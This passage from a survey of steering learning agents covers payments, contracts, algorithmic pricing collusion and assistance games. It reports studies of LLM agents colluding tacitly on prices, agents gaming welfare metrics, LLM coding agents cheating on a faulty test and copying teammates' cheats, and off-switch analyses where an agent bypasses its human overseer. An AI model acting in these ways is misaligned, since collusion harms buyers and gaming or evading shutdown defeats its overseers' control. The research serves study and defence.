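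These amounts matter most to an outsider who pays real money, since rewards that a developer gives during training cost almost nothing.

Steering is harder in sequential games, where agents move in turn and the payer may see only the moves they actually make. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that when the payer sees only those moves, no fixed limit on payments per round works for every game. Their example is a stag hunt with n players. Chance either sends one player to hunt alone or starts a group hunt in which the players choose in turn. A player hunting alone gets 0.5 for hare and nothing for stag. In a group hunt, everyone gets 1 if all choose stag, but the first player to choose hare ends the hunt and everyone gets nothing. The n solo hunts and the group hunt are all equally likely, and players cannot tell which one they are in.

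Suppose everyone chooses hare and the payer wants to tempt one player to choose stag. If it pays her for choosing stag when she is hunting alone, it must keep paying once everyone hunts stag. It can otherwise pay her only in a group hunt where she moves first and chooses stag, and the next player chooses hare. This happens 1/n times as often as she hunts alone, so the payment has to exceed n/2. With 100 players, it has to be more than 50 times the largest payoff in the game.

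Steering works again if the promised payments can grow with the number of rounds, but the guarantee is much weaker. Reducing the limit on the average payment to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many when agents move simultaneously. A payer that can see the agents' complete strategies avoids this problem. A platform that runs the agents' code might be able to see them, since it could check what an agent would have done in situations that did not arise.

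Payments alone cannot always keep agents at an equilibrium in which they must randomise. To keep them there, the payer must also privately recommend actions to the agents, as the mediator does in a correlated equilibrium.

### When the payer does not know the agents' payoffs

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why we can't always measure how much an agent prefers one action to another by raising the payment for the less attractive action until the agent switches. As in the Up and Down game, a no-regret learner's response depends on its whole history. If the learner has so far earned 1,000 more than any fixed action would have, it can do almost anything for the next 1,000 rounds and still have no regret.

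In their solution, the payer lowers the payment each round for the actions the agent favours and raises it for the others, keeping the total fixed. The agent keeps moving towards whichever action is now worth most to it, including the payment. Over time, the average payments come to cancel the agent's preferences exactly, and so reveal them. If action A is worth 0.8 to the agent, action B is worth 0.2 and the payments must add up to 2, the averages approach 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B. The difference of 0.6 is the strength of the agent's preference for A over B.

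When there are several agents, the payer studies them one at a time, telling each of the others which action to take and paying them well to comply. It has to repeat this for every combination of the others' actions, and ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. Once the payer has estimated the payoffs, it computes the best outcome it can induce and steers the agents there, paying slightly more to allow for errors in the estimates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the payer's average result approaches the best that any payer could guarantee against no-regret learners, even a payer that knew the game from the start.

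The ability to pay matters when steering a learner. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a player that cannot pay the learner and can influence it only through its own moves. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite the paper as showing that such a player cannot, in general, discover the learner's payoffs without knowing how the learner's algorithm works.

### A principal that learns which contracts to offer

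Contracts like those Holmstrom and Milgrom studied cover a single choice, but an AI agent often makes a long series of choices, each affecting the next. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the principal offers a new contract at every step. The principal sees the result of the agent's action but not the action itself, and can pay the agent but not fine it.

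In the last step of one of their examples, the agent can take an action that costs it 0.8 and brings a good result 90% of the time, or a free action that brings one 10% of the time. A good result is worth 1.56 to the principal. The table shows what happens when the principal pays different amounts for a good result.

| Payment for a good result | Agent's action | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
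| 0 | Free | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | Free | 0.06 |
| 1 | Costly | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | Costly | 0.41 |

At a payment of 1, the agent is indifferent, and the theory assumes that it then does what the principal prefers. To find the best contracts for a whole series of steps, Ivanov and colleagues use an alternating algorithm:

1. The principal starts with any contracts, such as paying nothing.
2. The agent learns its best response to them.
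3. The principal learns the best contract for every situation, given how the agent now responds.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until the contracts stop changing.

If the interaction lasts T steps, this takes at most T + 1 rounds. Choices in the last step have no later consequences, so the players settle those first, then the choices in the step before, and so on back to the first. The result is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response in every situation that could arise, including those that never do, which rules out empty threats. The principal may therefore earn less than if it could commit to all its future contracts in advance, but it does not need anyone to enforce such a commitment.

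The table also shows that a principal that underestimates the necessary payment by 1% loses almost 90% of its gain. Ivanov and colleagues therefore propose small extra payments, which they call nudges, and prove a limit on how much the principal can lose when it uses them. In tests on randomly generated decision trees, the principal came within 1 to 2% of the optimum even without nudges.

They also tested contracts in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, so the two do best together if each leaves the other's coins alone. Selfish agents take both colours. The researchers trained a principal to maximise the agents' combined reward with the smallest possible payments that make its recommended action best for each agent whatever the other does. They then trained new agents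 from scratch under the principal's contracts. These agents followed the recommendations in 80 to 90% of situations and did almost as well as fully cooperative agents. The payments totalled just over 30% of the reward the agents collected. Spending the same amount on a constant percentage bonus worked much less well.

In these experiments, the training program pays the agents and enforces the contracts. During its own training, the principal also had access to the agents' estimates of how good each action was. Outside a laboratory, it would probably have to infer them from the agents' behaviour.

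Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains a principal to offer linear contracts to several different agents, which can reject any contract they expect to lose by. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and the agent disagree about how actions affect the environment, and the principal has to infer what the agent believes. Such disagreements can raise the required payment. If the agent in the table thought the costly action succeeded only 70% of the time, the principal would have to pay it 1.33 instead of 1.

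### Estimating the smallest sufficient transfer

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, also studies a principal and an agent that both learn over many steps, but here the principal sees the agent's actions and aims to maximise their combined reward. In the first phase, it estimates the smallest payment that would make the agent willing to take each action a in each situation s:

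τ(s, a) = max over a′ of [Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes an action and then acts in its own interest. The principal offers a fixed payment for a batch of episodes, observes how often the agent takes the action, and then raises or lowers the offer, halving the range of possible values each time. In the second phase, the principal uses these payments to learn which actions are worth paying for.

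Suppose a fast route is worth 5 to the agent but causes pollution that costs the principal 4, while a clean detour is worth 3 to the agent. The principal must pay the agent at least 2 to take the detour. It would rather pay 2 than lose 4, so it pays, and the combined reward rises from 1 to 3. If the pollution cost only 1, the principal would not pay for the detour, and the combined reward would be higher without it. Because the payment equals what the agent gives up, a principal that considers only its own costs still chooses the route with the highest combined reward.

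Helou states a theorem that the average shortfall from the best combined reward vanishes over time if the agent has low regret and visits every situation often enough. But the definition of low regret is too weak as written, because it compares the agent's results with those of the policy that would be best for it without payments. An agent that ignored every offer could meet this standard, and the principal could not steer it. The argument works only if the agent comes close to its best response to the offers in each batch. Ordinary no-regret learning does not guarantee this, for the reason Zhang, Chen and colleagues give.

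A far-sighted agent might also profit by misleading the principal. In the pollution example, it could refuse every offer below 3 during the first phase. The principal would conclude that the detour costs 3 and would overpay by 1 from then on. Helou cites research on agents that manipulate a learning principal, but the mechanism has no defence against such agents.

The paper's simulation tests a simpler scheme than the two-phase mechanism. Helou used the agent's known costs to set a fixed subsidy for taking the detour. The subsidy reduced pollution and raised the combined reward, but this is not evidence that the two-phase mechanism can find the right payments by itself.

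### Contracts between agents

Agents can also pay one another. Suppose the two prisoners sign a contract under which a prisoner who confesses pays the other 2.5. If both confess, the payments cancel.

| | Partner silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| **Confess** | 1.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Staying silent is now the dominant strategy for both prisoners, and no outsider has to pay for it. Each prisoner expects a payoff of 3 with the contract and 2 without it, so both have reason to sign.

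Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, extended this to games with many steps. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what happens, and the contract takes effect only if all the others accept. They prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium then gives the agents the highest possible combined reward, under these conditions:

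- All agents observe the complete state of the game.
- The proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, including fines as large as anything an agent could gain over the whole game.
- Only one agent makes proposals.
- The environment carries out the transfers automatically, so no agent can break a contract it has accepted.

The proof starts from the fact that the other agents reject any contract that leaves them worse off than they would be without one. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest combined reward minus what the others would earn without a contract. It can get this amount with a contract that prescribes the best joint plan, fines any departure from it, and charges the others a signing fee equal to everything they would gain from the plan. A less efficient plan would leave less for the proposer, so the proposer prefers the efficient one.

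The proposer therefore keeps the entire benefit. In the prisoners' case, the proposer would end up with 4 and its partner with 2, which is what the partner would get without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the result can fail if the agents take turns to propose, even though that might seem fairer. It can fail because an agent may use one contract to improve its bargaining position for the next.

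The experiments gave the agents much simpler contracts, each with a single number to negotiate. In a game called Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, and the contract sets a payment for each piece of waste removed. In another game, an ambulance pays the cars ahead of it to let it through.

Standard reinforcement learning worked well in the simple games but often failed in the complex ones, perhaps because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The paper's training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), separates these tasks. The agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts. MOCA then freezes their play while they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

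The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs of each setup. In the complex games, MOCA matched or beat a single controller that chose every agent's action, except in a two-agent game with so many apples that there was little conflict to resolve. The controller was an imperfect benchmark because the number of joint actions it must consider grows exponentially with the number of agents. In a simple game about contributing to a common fund, both the controller and standard reinforcement learning did better than MOCA.

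A contract of this kind also rewards only part of what its designer wants. Paying agents for each piece of waste they remove works in Cleanup, but an agent that could also dump waste would earn money by dumping it and picking it up again.

### Language models that negotiate their own terms

In recent experiments, language models write the contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 play four games in which each player is tempted to take advantage of the others, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. It compared contracts with three alternatives, including repeated games between the same players and games in which players change partners but can see each other's records.

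The third alternative is a mediator that announces its plan in advance and acts for any player that delegates its decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could keep silent for both players if both delegate, and confess for a player that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than confessing, and it is better if the other player also delegates. This requires no payments, but the mediator must control the actions of the players that delegate.

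For contracts and mediators, each model wrote a proposal, and the models then voted on which one to use. In the table, 0% is what players earn when everyone acts selfishly and 100% is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually became more common.

| | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
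| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, full records | 23% | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms except a more limited version of the records can support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so theory alone would not have predicted such large differences. Rejecting every contract and acting selfishly is also an equilibrium here. Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger result that rules out bad equilibria, but it depends on a single proposer.

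Some models gained much more from contracts than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% on average, more than its share under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A contract can therefore raise the total payoff but leave a principal with a poor deal if its agent negotiates badly.

Payments in these games are made in points, and each model was prompted to maximise its own points. The results are good evidence that models can reason about contracts, but they don't show whether a payment would motivate a model without that instruction. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that it might not.

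In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared ways of enforcing an agreement. Two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player starts with chips mostly of one colour, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but a player can break its promise after the other has helped it.

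The researchers added three kinds of binding contract. In the first, a judge model turns the negotiated terms into code that transfers chips automatically, and a player scores zero if it no longer has a chip it promised. In the second, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers the move. The third transfers points at the end of the game, so a player that needs help can offer some of the points it wins in return. Contracts that the models negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

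A contract written in code runs exactly as written, even in cases the parties overlooked. A judge can consider what the parties meant, but this gives an agent a reason to word its promises so that the judge will later interpret them in its favour. Wyse and colleagues found their judge highly accurate, though the players in their games were not training against it.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests a wider range of mechanisms, including sanctions and courts, in a simulated marketplace with language-model attackers whose prompts the researchers optimised for attacking it. It also describes earlier work in which agents exploited how social welfare was measured without making anyone better off, some by manipulating the state of the game and others by bypassing its rules. A contract that pays for an improvement in such a measure would reward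 both kinds of exploit.

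## Collusion and copied cheating among agents

Auctions, debates and peer prediction all rely on agents competing with one another for scores. But agents that meet repeatedly may do better if they all compete less, which harms a buyer or a principal. Researchers have studied this most closely in pricing, where they can calculate both the competitive price and the price a cartel would choose.

### How the threat of retaliation sustains high prices

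Many of the experiments use the same simulated market. Each seller's product costs 1 to make, and buyers prefer cheaper products but also differ in taste, so a seller who charges slightly more than the others keeps some customers. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price is what one owner of all the products would charge. The table shows both prices and each seller's profit per round at each price, assuming 100 potential buyers.

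| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Monopoly price | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Profit if all charge the competitive price | 22.3 | 8.1 |
| Profit if all charge the monopoly price | 33.7 | 20.1 |
| Profit from undercutting rivals at the monopoly price | 41.2 | 35.5 |

In a single round, a seller whose rival charges 1.93 would cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 41.2. But suppose each seller follows a rule called *grim trigger*: charge the monopoly price until somebody charges less, and then charge the competitive price forever. Undercutting now brings 41.2 once and 22.3 in every later round, while holding the price brings 33.7 every time. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Holding the price is better if

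δ ≥ (undercutting profit − monopoly-price profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit)

This threshold is about 0.4 with two sellers and rises to 0.56 with four, because a seller with more rivals can take more customers from them. Sellers that change their prices daily would easily meet either threshold, since few businesses value tomorrow's profit at only half of today's.

The sellers never have to communicate, so economists call this *tacit collusion*. Hartline notes that current law on collusion mainly targets explicit agreements. Repeated play can also be useful to a principal, as in CoopEval, where it made language models more cooperative. But the theory shows only that high prices can last. Competitive prices and many prices in between are also equilibria of the repeated game, and only experiments can show which of them learning agents reach.

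### From Q-learning to language models

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran this market with *Q-learning* programs, which estimate the long-run profit from each price in each situation and update the estimates as they go. Here, the situation was the previous round's prices. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own before returning to the high price. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and Hartline points out that a regulator who inspected their source code would have found no intent to collude. Later researchers showed that some learning programs reach high prices by mistake, for example because they stop experimenting too early. Q-learning sellers are also less practical because they need long training.

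Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. They gave each copy the past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. They ran each of two prompts 21 times. Both prompts included an instruction to seek the highest long-run profit. The first also included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the second included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Neither mentioned collusion. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were much higher under the first, where they exceeded even the monopoly price in some runs.

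The agents seem to set high prices partly to avoid retaliation. The researchers reset finished runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had in the original run.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a weaker result. Under the profitability prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Changing one sentence in the prompt can therefore change whether this model's prices look collusive.

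Companies increasingly let a model write such prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model review results from several markets and repeatedly revise a prompt shared by both sellers. Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier and the sellers divided the profit more evenly. The revised prompts, which also worked in new markets, included advice to keep a stable discount relative to the rival and avoid identical prices. Because the sellers shared a prompt, the experiment is closer to two companies buying their pricing tool from the same supplier than to two companies each tuning their own.

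### Collusion among sellers that differ

Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted with noise, unequal demand and newer models. Other experiments suggest that collusion is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set an agent's patience by telling it in the prompt how far ahead to maximise profit.

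| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One model with more access to rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
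| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The 36% for three sellers does not necessarily mean they colluded more successfully than two did. In the standard market, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three, so prices have more room to rise when there is a third seller.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers used inexpensive models from four companies, with little or no reasoning before each answer. The study measured the share of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing that sellers captured. Sellers captured 79% in markets with only Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% in those with only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 24% in those with only a DeepSeek model. In markets with only GPT-5 nano, they captured none because their average price drifted to 2.62, so far above the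 monopoly price that many buyers left.

Mixing the models had no consistent effect. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92%, two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers 33%, and one seller of each kind 2%. On average, mixed markets captured 31% and uniform ones 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. No particular mixture's effect remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

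These findings are compatible if collusion depends on sellers settling on a high price and keeping it. A short-sighted seller has reason to undercut, and a seller that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot reliably punish a price cut. A Q-learning program does not recognise the pricing patterns a language model uses to try to cooperate. Differences in model size or supplier need not cause any of these problems. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

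Retaliation may matter less than theory suggests. After the first 30 rounds of Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. High prices lasted largely because sellers seldom took advantage of each other's high prices. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers priced a little lower and earned the most, while Gemini sellers, which tended to raise prices, earned less than DeepSeek or Claude sellers. An agent trained to exploit such passive rivals might end the collusion, or it might learn to keep its rivals' prices high and profit from them.

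*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and named one price per round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of their own results and periodically set probabilities over possible prices moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers mixed the two setups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both could stay above cost. Testing only the model and its prompt would miss these effects.

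Reading the agents' written reasoning does not reliably detect collusion either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found no significant relation across nine models between how faithfully a model's reasoning reflected its pricing and how collusive that pricing was.

### Auditing sellers by their regret

Hartline reviews a proposal to judge sellers by their prices instead of their code or intentions. A seller counts as competitive if its swap regret, the amount it could have gained by replacing each price with a fixed substitute, falls towards zero. A suitable learning algorithm lets any seller meet this standard without its rivals' cooperation.

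Collusion leaves regret because the calculation takes the rivals' prices as given. If two sellers both charge 1.93, either could have earned 41.2 instead of 33.7 by charging 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.93, so each has a regret of 7.5 per round. The calculation leaves out the threat of a price war, which makes the high price worthwhile. Bichler and colleagues cite a result that, in the market where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, two sellers with no swap regret can earn at most the margin of the smallest possible price step. Low ordinary regret does not rule out high prices.

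The audit works as follows:

1. The regulator collects a seller's prices and sales. The seller must try every price now and then, so that the regulator can estimate what the other prices would have earned.
2. The regulator doesn't know the seller's costs, so it looks for the cost at which the seller's regret would be lowest.
3. With high probability, the test passes a seller whose regret is at most a chosen target r and fails one whose regret exceeds 2r. Between the two, it guarantees nothing.

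The number of rounds this requires is at most proportional to

(k × highest price / (α × r))² × log(k / error probability)

where k is the number of possible prices and α is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any of them. With ten prices, each tried at least 1% of the time, a target of 5% of the highest price and an error probability of 5%, the expression is about 2 billion. The true requirement may be much lower, because this is a worst-case bound, but it shows how expensive rare experiments make the test. Later work relaxes the assumptions that the regulator knows the possible prices and that the seller tries each one often enough.

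A seller passes the audit if it responded well to its rivals' prices, given some cost it might have. In the two-seller market, 1.93 is the best response to a rival's 1.93 for a seller whose cost is 1.53. Two sellers with a real cost of 1 could therefore charge that monopoly price, except during the required experiments, and still pass. The regulator would need separate evidence about costs to catch them. Sellers whose prices move through price wars would find it harder to pass, because all their prices must be consistent with a single cost.

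The audit also allows sellers to act on private information that is correlated with their rivals', so it may pass sellers that coordinate through a shared data supplier. A seller that fails has not necessarily colluded, because, as Hartline notes, a seller that overcharges out of ignorance looks the same as one that does so to get rivals to raise their prices.

### Warnings, fines and new competitors

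A regulator can also try to change the sellers' behaviour directly. Garra tested three ways of doing this, with seven runs for each prompt. The table gives the average price on a scale where 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price.

| | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt | Runs above the competitive price (profitability prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 57% | −17% | 7 of 7 |
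| Warning that the market is monitored | 24% | −4% | 6 of 7 |
| Damages deducted from profit | 8% | −9% | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller with random prices | −37% | −57% | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents knew nothing about the rule and saw only their reduced profits, so the experiment supports the idea that changing payoffs can work even if agents don't understand why. But the regulator calculated the damages from the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate. The size of each effect is also uncertain because there were so few runs. The main statistical tests compared the two prompts with each other, not each intervention with no intervention.

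Garra's extra seller had the largest effect, although a third seller in Keppo and colleagues' experiment went along with higher prices. The results probably differ because Garra's seller chose prices at random around the old competitive level and never reacted to the other two, so they could not draw it into tacit collusion. It also took customers from them, as any competitor would.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller system of enforcement. Their market uses Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms choose how much of each of two goods to produce, and they can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one good.

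The enforcement system follows a *governance graph*, a public file that lists the possible legal states of a firm, the evidence that moves it from one state to another, and the penalties. A program looks for warning signs such as synchronised moves, one firm dominating a good, or a firm specialising in one. A firm that triggers them moves from good standing to a warning, then to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally to suspension. Good behaviour earns credits that reduce the fines. The system should deter collusion if

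probability of detection × expected penalty ≥ gain from collusion

If collusion brings an extra 100 per round and the program detects it a quarter of the time, the average penalty when it is detected must be at least 400 to cancel the gain.

The researchers compared this system to having no governance and to banning collusion in the prompt. They ran each version 90 times, using three models and all three pairings of them. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

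| | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 6% |

The graph reduced the average grade for every model and every pair, while the ban made GPT-5 Mini's grade slightly worse. However, the grade depends on concentration and specialisation, which the system also punishes. Two firms could avoid both by sharing each good equally while producing too little of it, and buyers would still pay high prices. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that.

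The threat of penalties alone did not deter the firms from colluding. The system imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty. The firms also received a notice every round that explained their status and how to recover, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the advice.

### How cheating spreads between teammates

Sellers collude because each of them profits from high prices. Agents can also misbehave together because they copy one another, even when their instructions and scoring stay the same. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

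Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

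Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of them cheated as well. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted. It also shows other agents how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. If the cheat is rejected, it no longer looks permitted, but other agents can still see how it was done.

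Warnings from honest teammates worked better, if they came in time. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated when it showed that the system had. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. After one planted agent cheated, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% did three rounds later. Warnings reduced the later figure to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It did carry over within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated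 on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not.

The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and most began with a planted cheat. An accepted cheat also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How readily a model copies cheats may depend on the task, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied them far more often than an OpenAI model did.

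### Mechanisms that assume independent agents

Incentive compatibility is of little use for predicting what happens after one agent misbehaves in view of the others. If 7% of agents cheat when alone, and each decides independently, a team of 16 has a 69% chance of containing at least one cheater. If the system then accepts the cheating and shows it to the team, most of the others may follow, whereas a principal that tested the agents one at a time would have expected about one cheater.

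Copying also undermines peer prediction and majority votes, since agents may agree because they copied the same trick rather than because their work is correct. Catching one cheat does not stop agents that have already seen it from using it. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that developers evaluate models while showing them other agents' graded work. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but these experiments have not tested it.

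Repeated contact is a separate problem because a solver and an auditor that train together could learn to collude, as two sellers do. A principal could change the pairings or limit what agents learn about one another's past behaviour. Unequal access to past prices weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' market. But agents that cannot see one another's work cannot build on it or warn one another, and such warnings were among the most effective protections in Vaid's teams.

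## Agents that treat their designer's objective as uncertain

Payments, audits and penalties are meant to restrain agents whose objectives differ from the principal's. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed changing the agent's objective instead. Their agent aims to give a human whatever she values but starts out uncertain what that is.

### One payoff, known only to the human

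*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, between a human and an agent. Both players get the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the agent has only a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible values of θ, which it updates by observing the human.

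An agent with a fixed reward has no reason to consider anything else. If designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly, even if the owner complains. In an assistance game, a complaint is evidence that the agent has misunderstood the objective θ, so it has a reason to stop. The agent also treats the designer's instructions only as evidence about θ, which makes sense if rewards, like contracts, are always incomplete.

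The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach the agent what she values. In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. An agent watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. An agent that expects her to work this way learns only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.04 less, but the agent can tell that she values paperclips and staples about equally. It then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

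*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that the agent in these games has to interpret her actions in light of her whole strategy. When she makes two paperclips, the agent can infer that θ is above 0.5 if she is simply working, but above about 0.55 if she is teaching.

### The off-switch game

An agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, an agent considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off.

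Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is, but the agent doesn't. Its options are then worth:

- 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 if it acts at once
- 0 if it switches itself off
- 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if it defers to a human who never makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the other options, whatever the agent believes, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The proof resembles the standard argument that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off, since the agent learns from the human's choice whether the action is good.

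If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4, so the agent bypasses a human who errs more often than that. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also analyse a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, assuming that the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to other beliefs and other kinds of error.

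### How deference disappears

If the agent thinks the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e). When *p* is at least 0.5, deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the human is wrong less often than the agent expects to be wrong by acting.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless human | Defers if the human's error rate is below |
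|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its designer's objective gains nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, and loses by deferring to anyone else. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the human first communicates her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the agent does not disable its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

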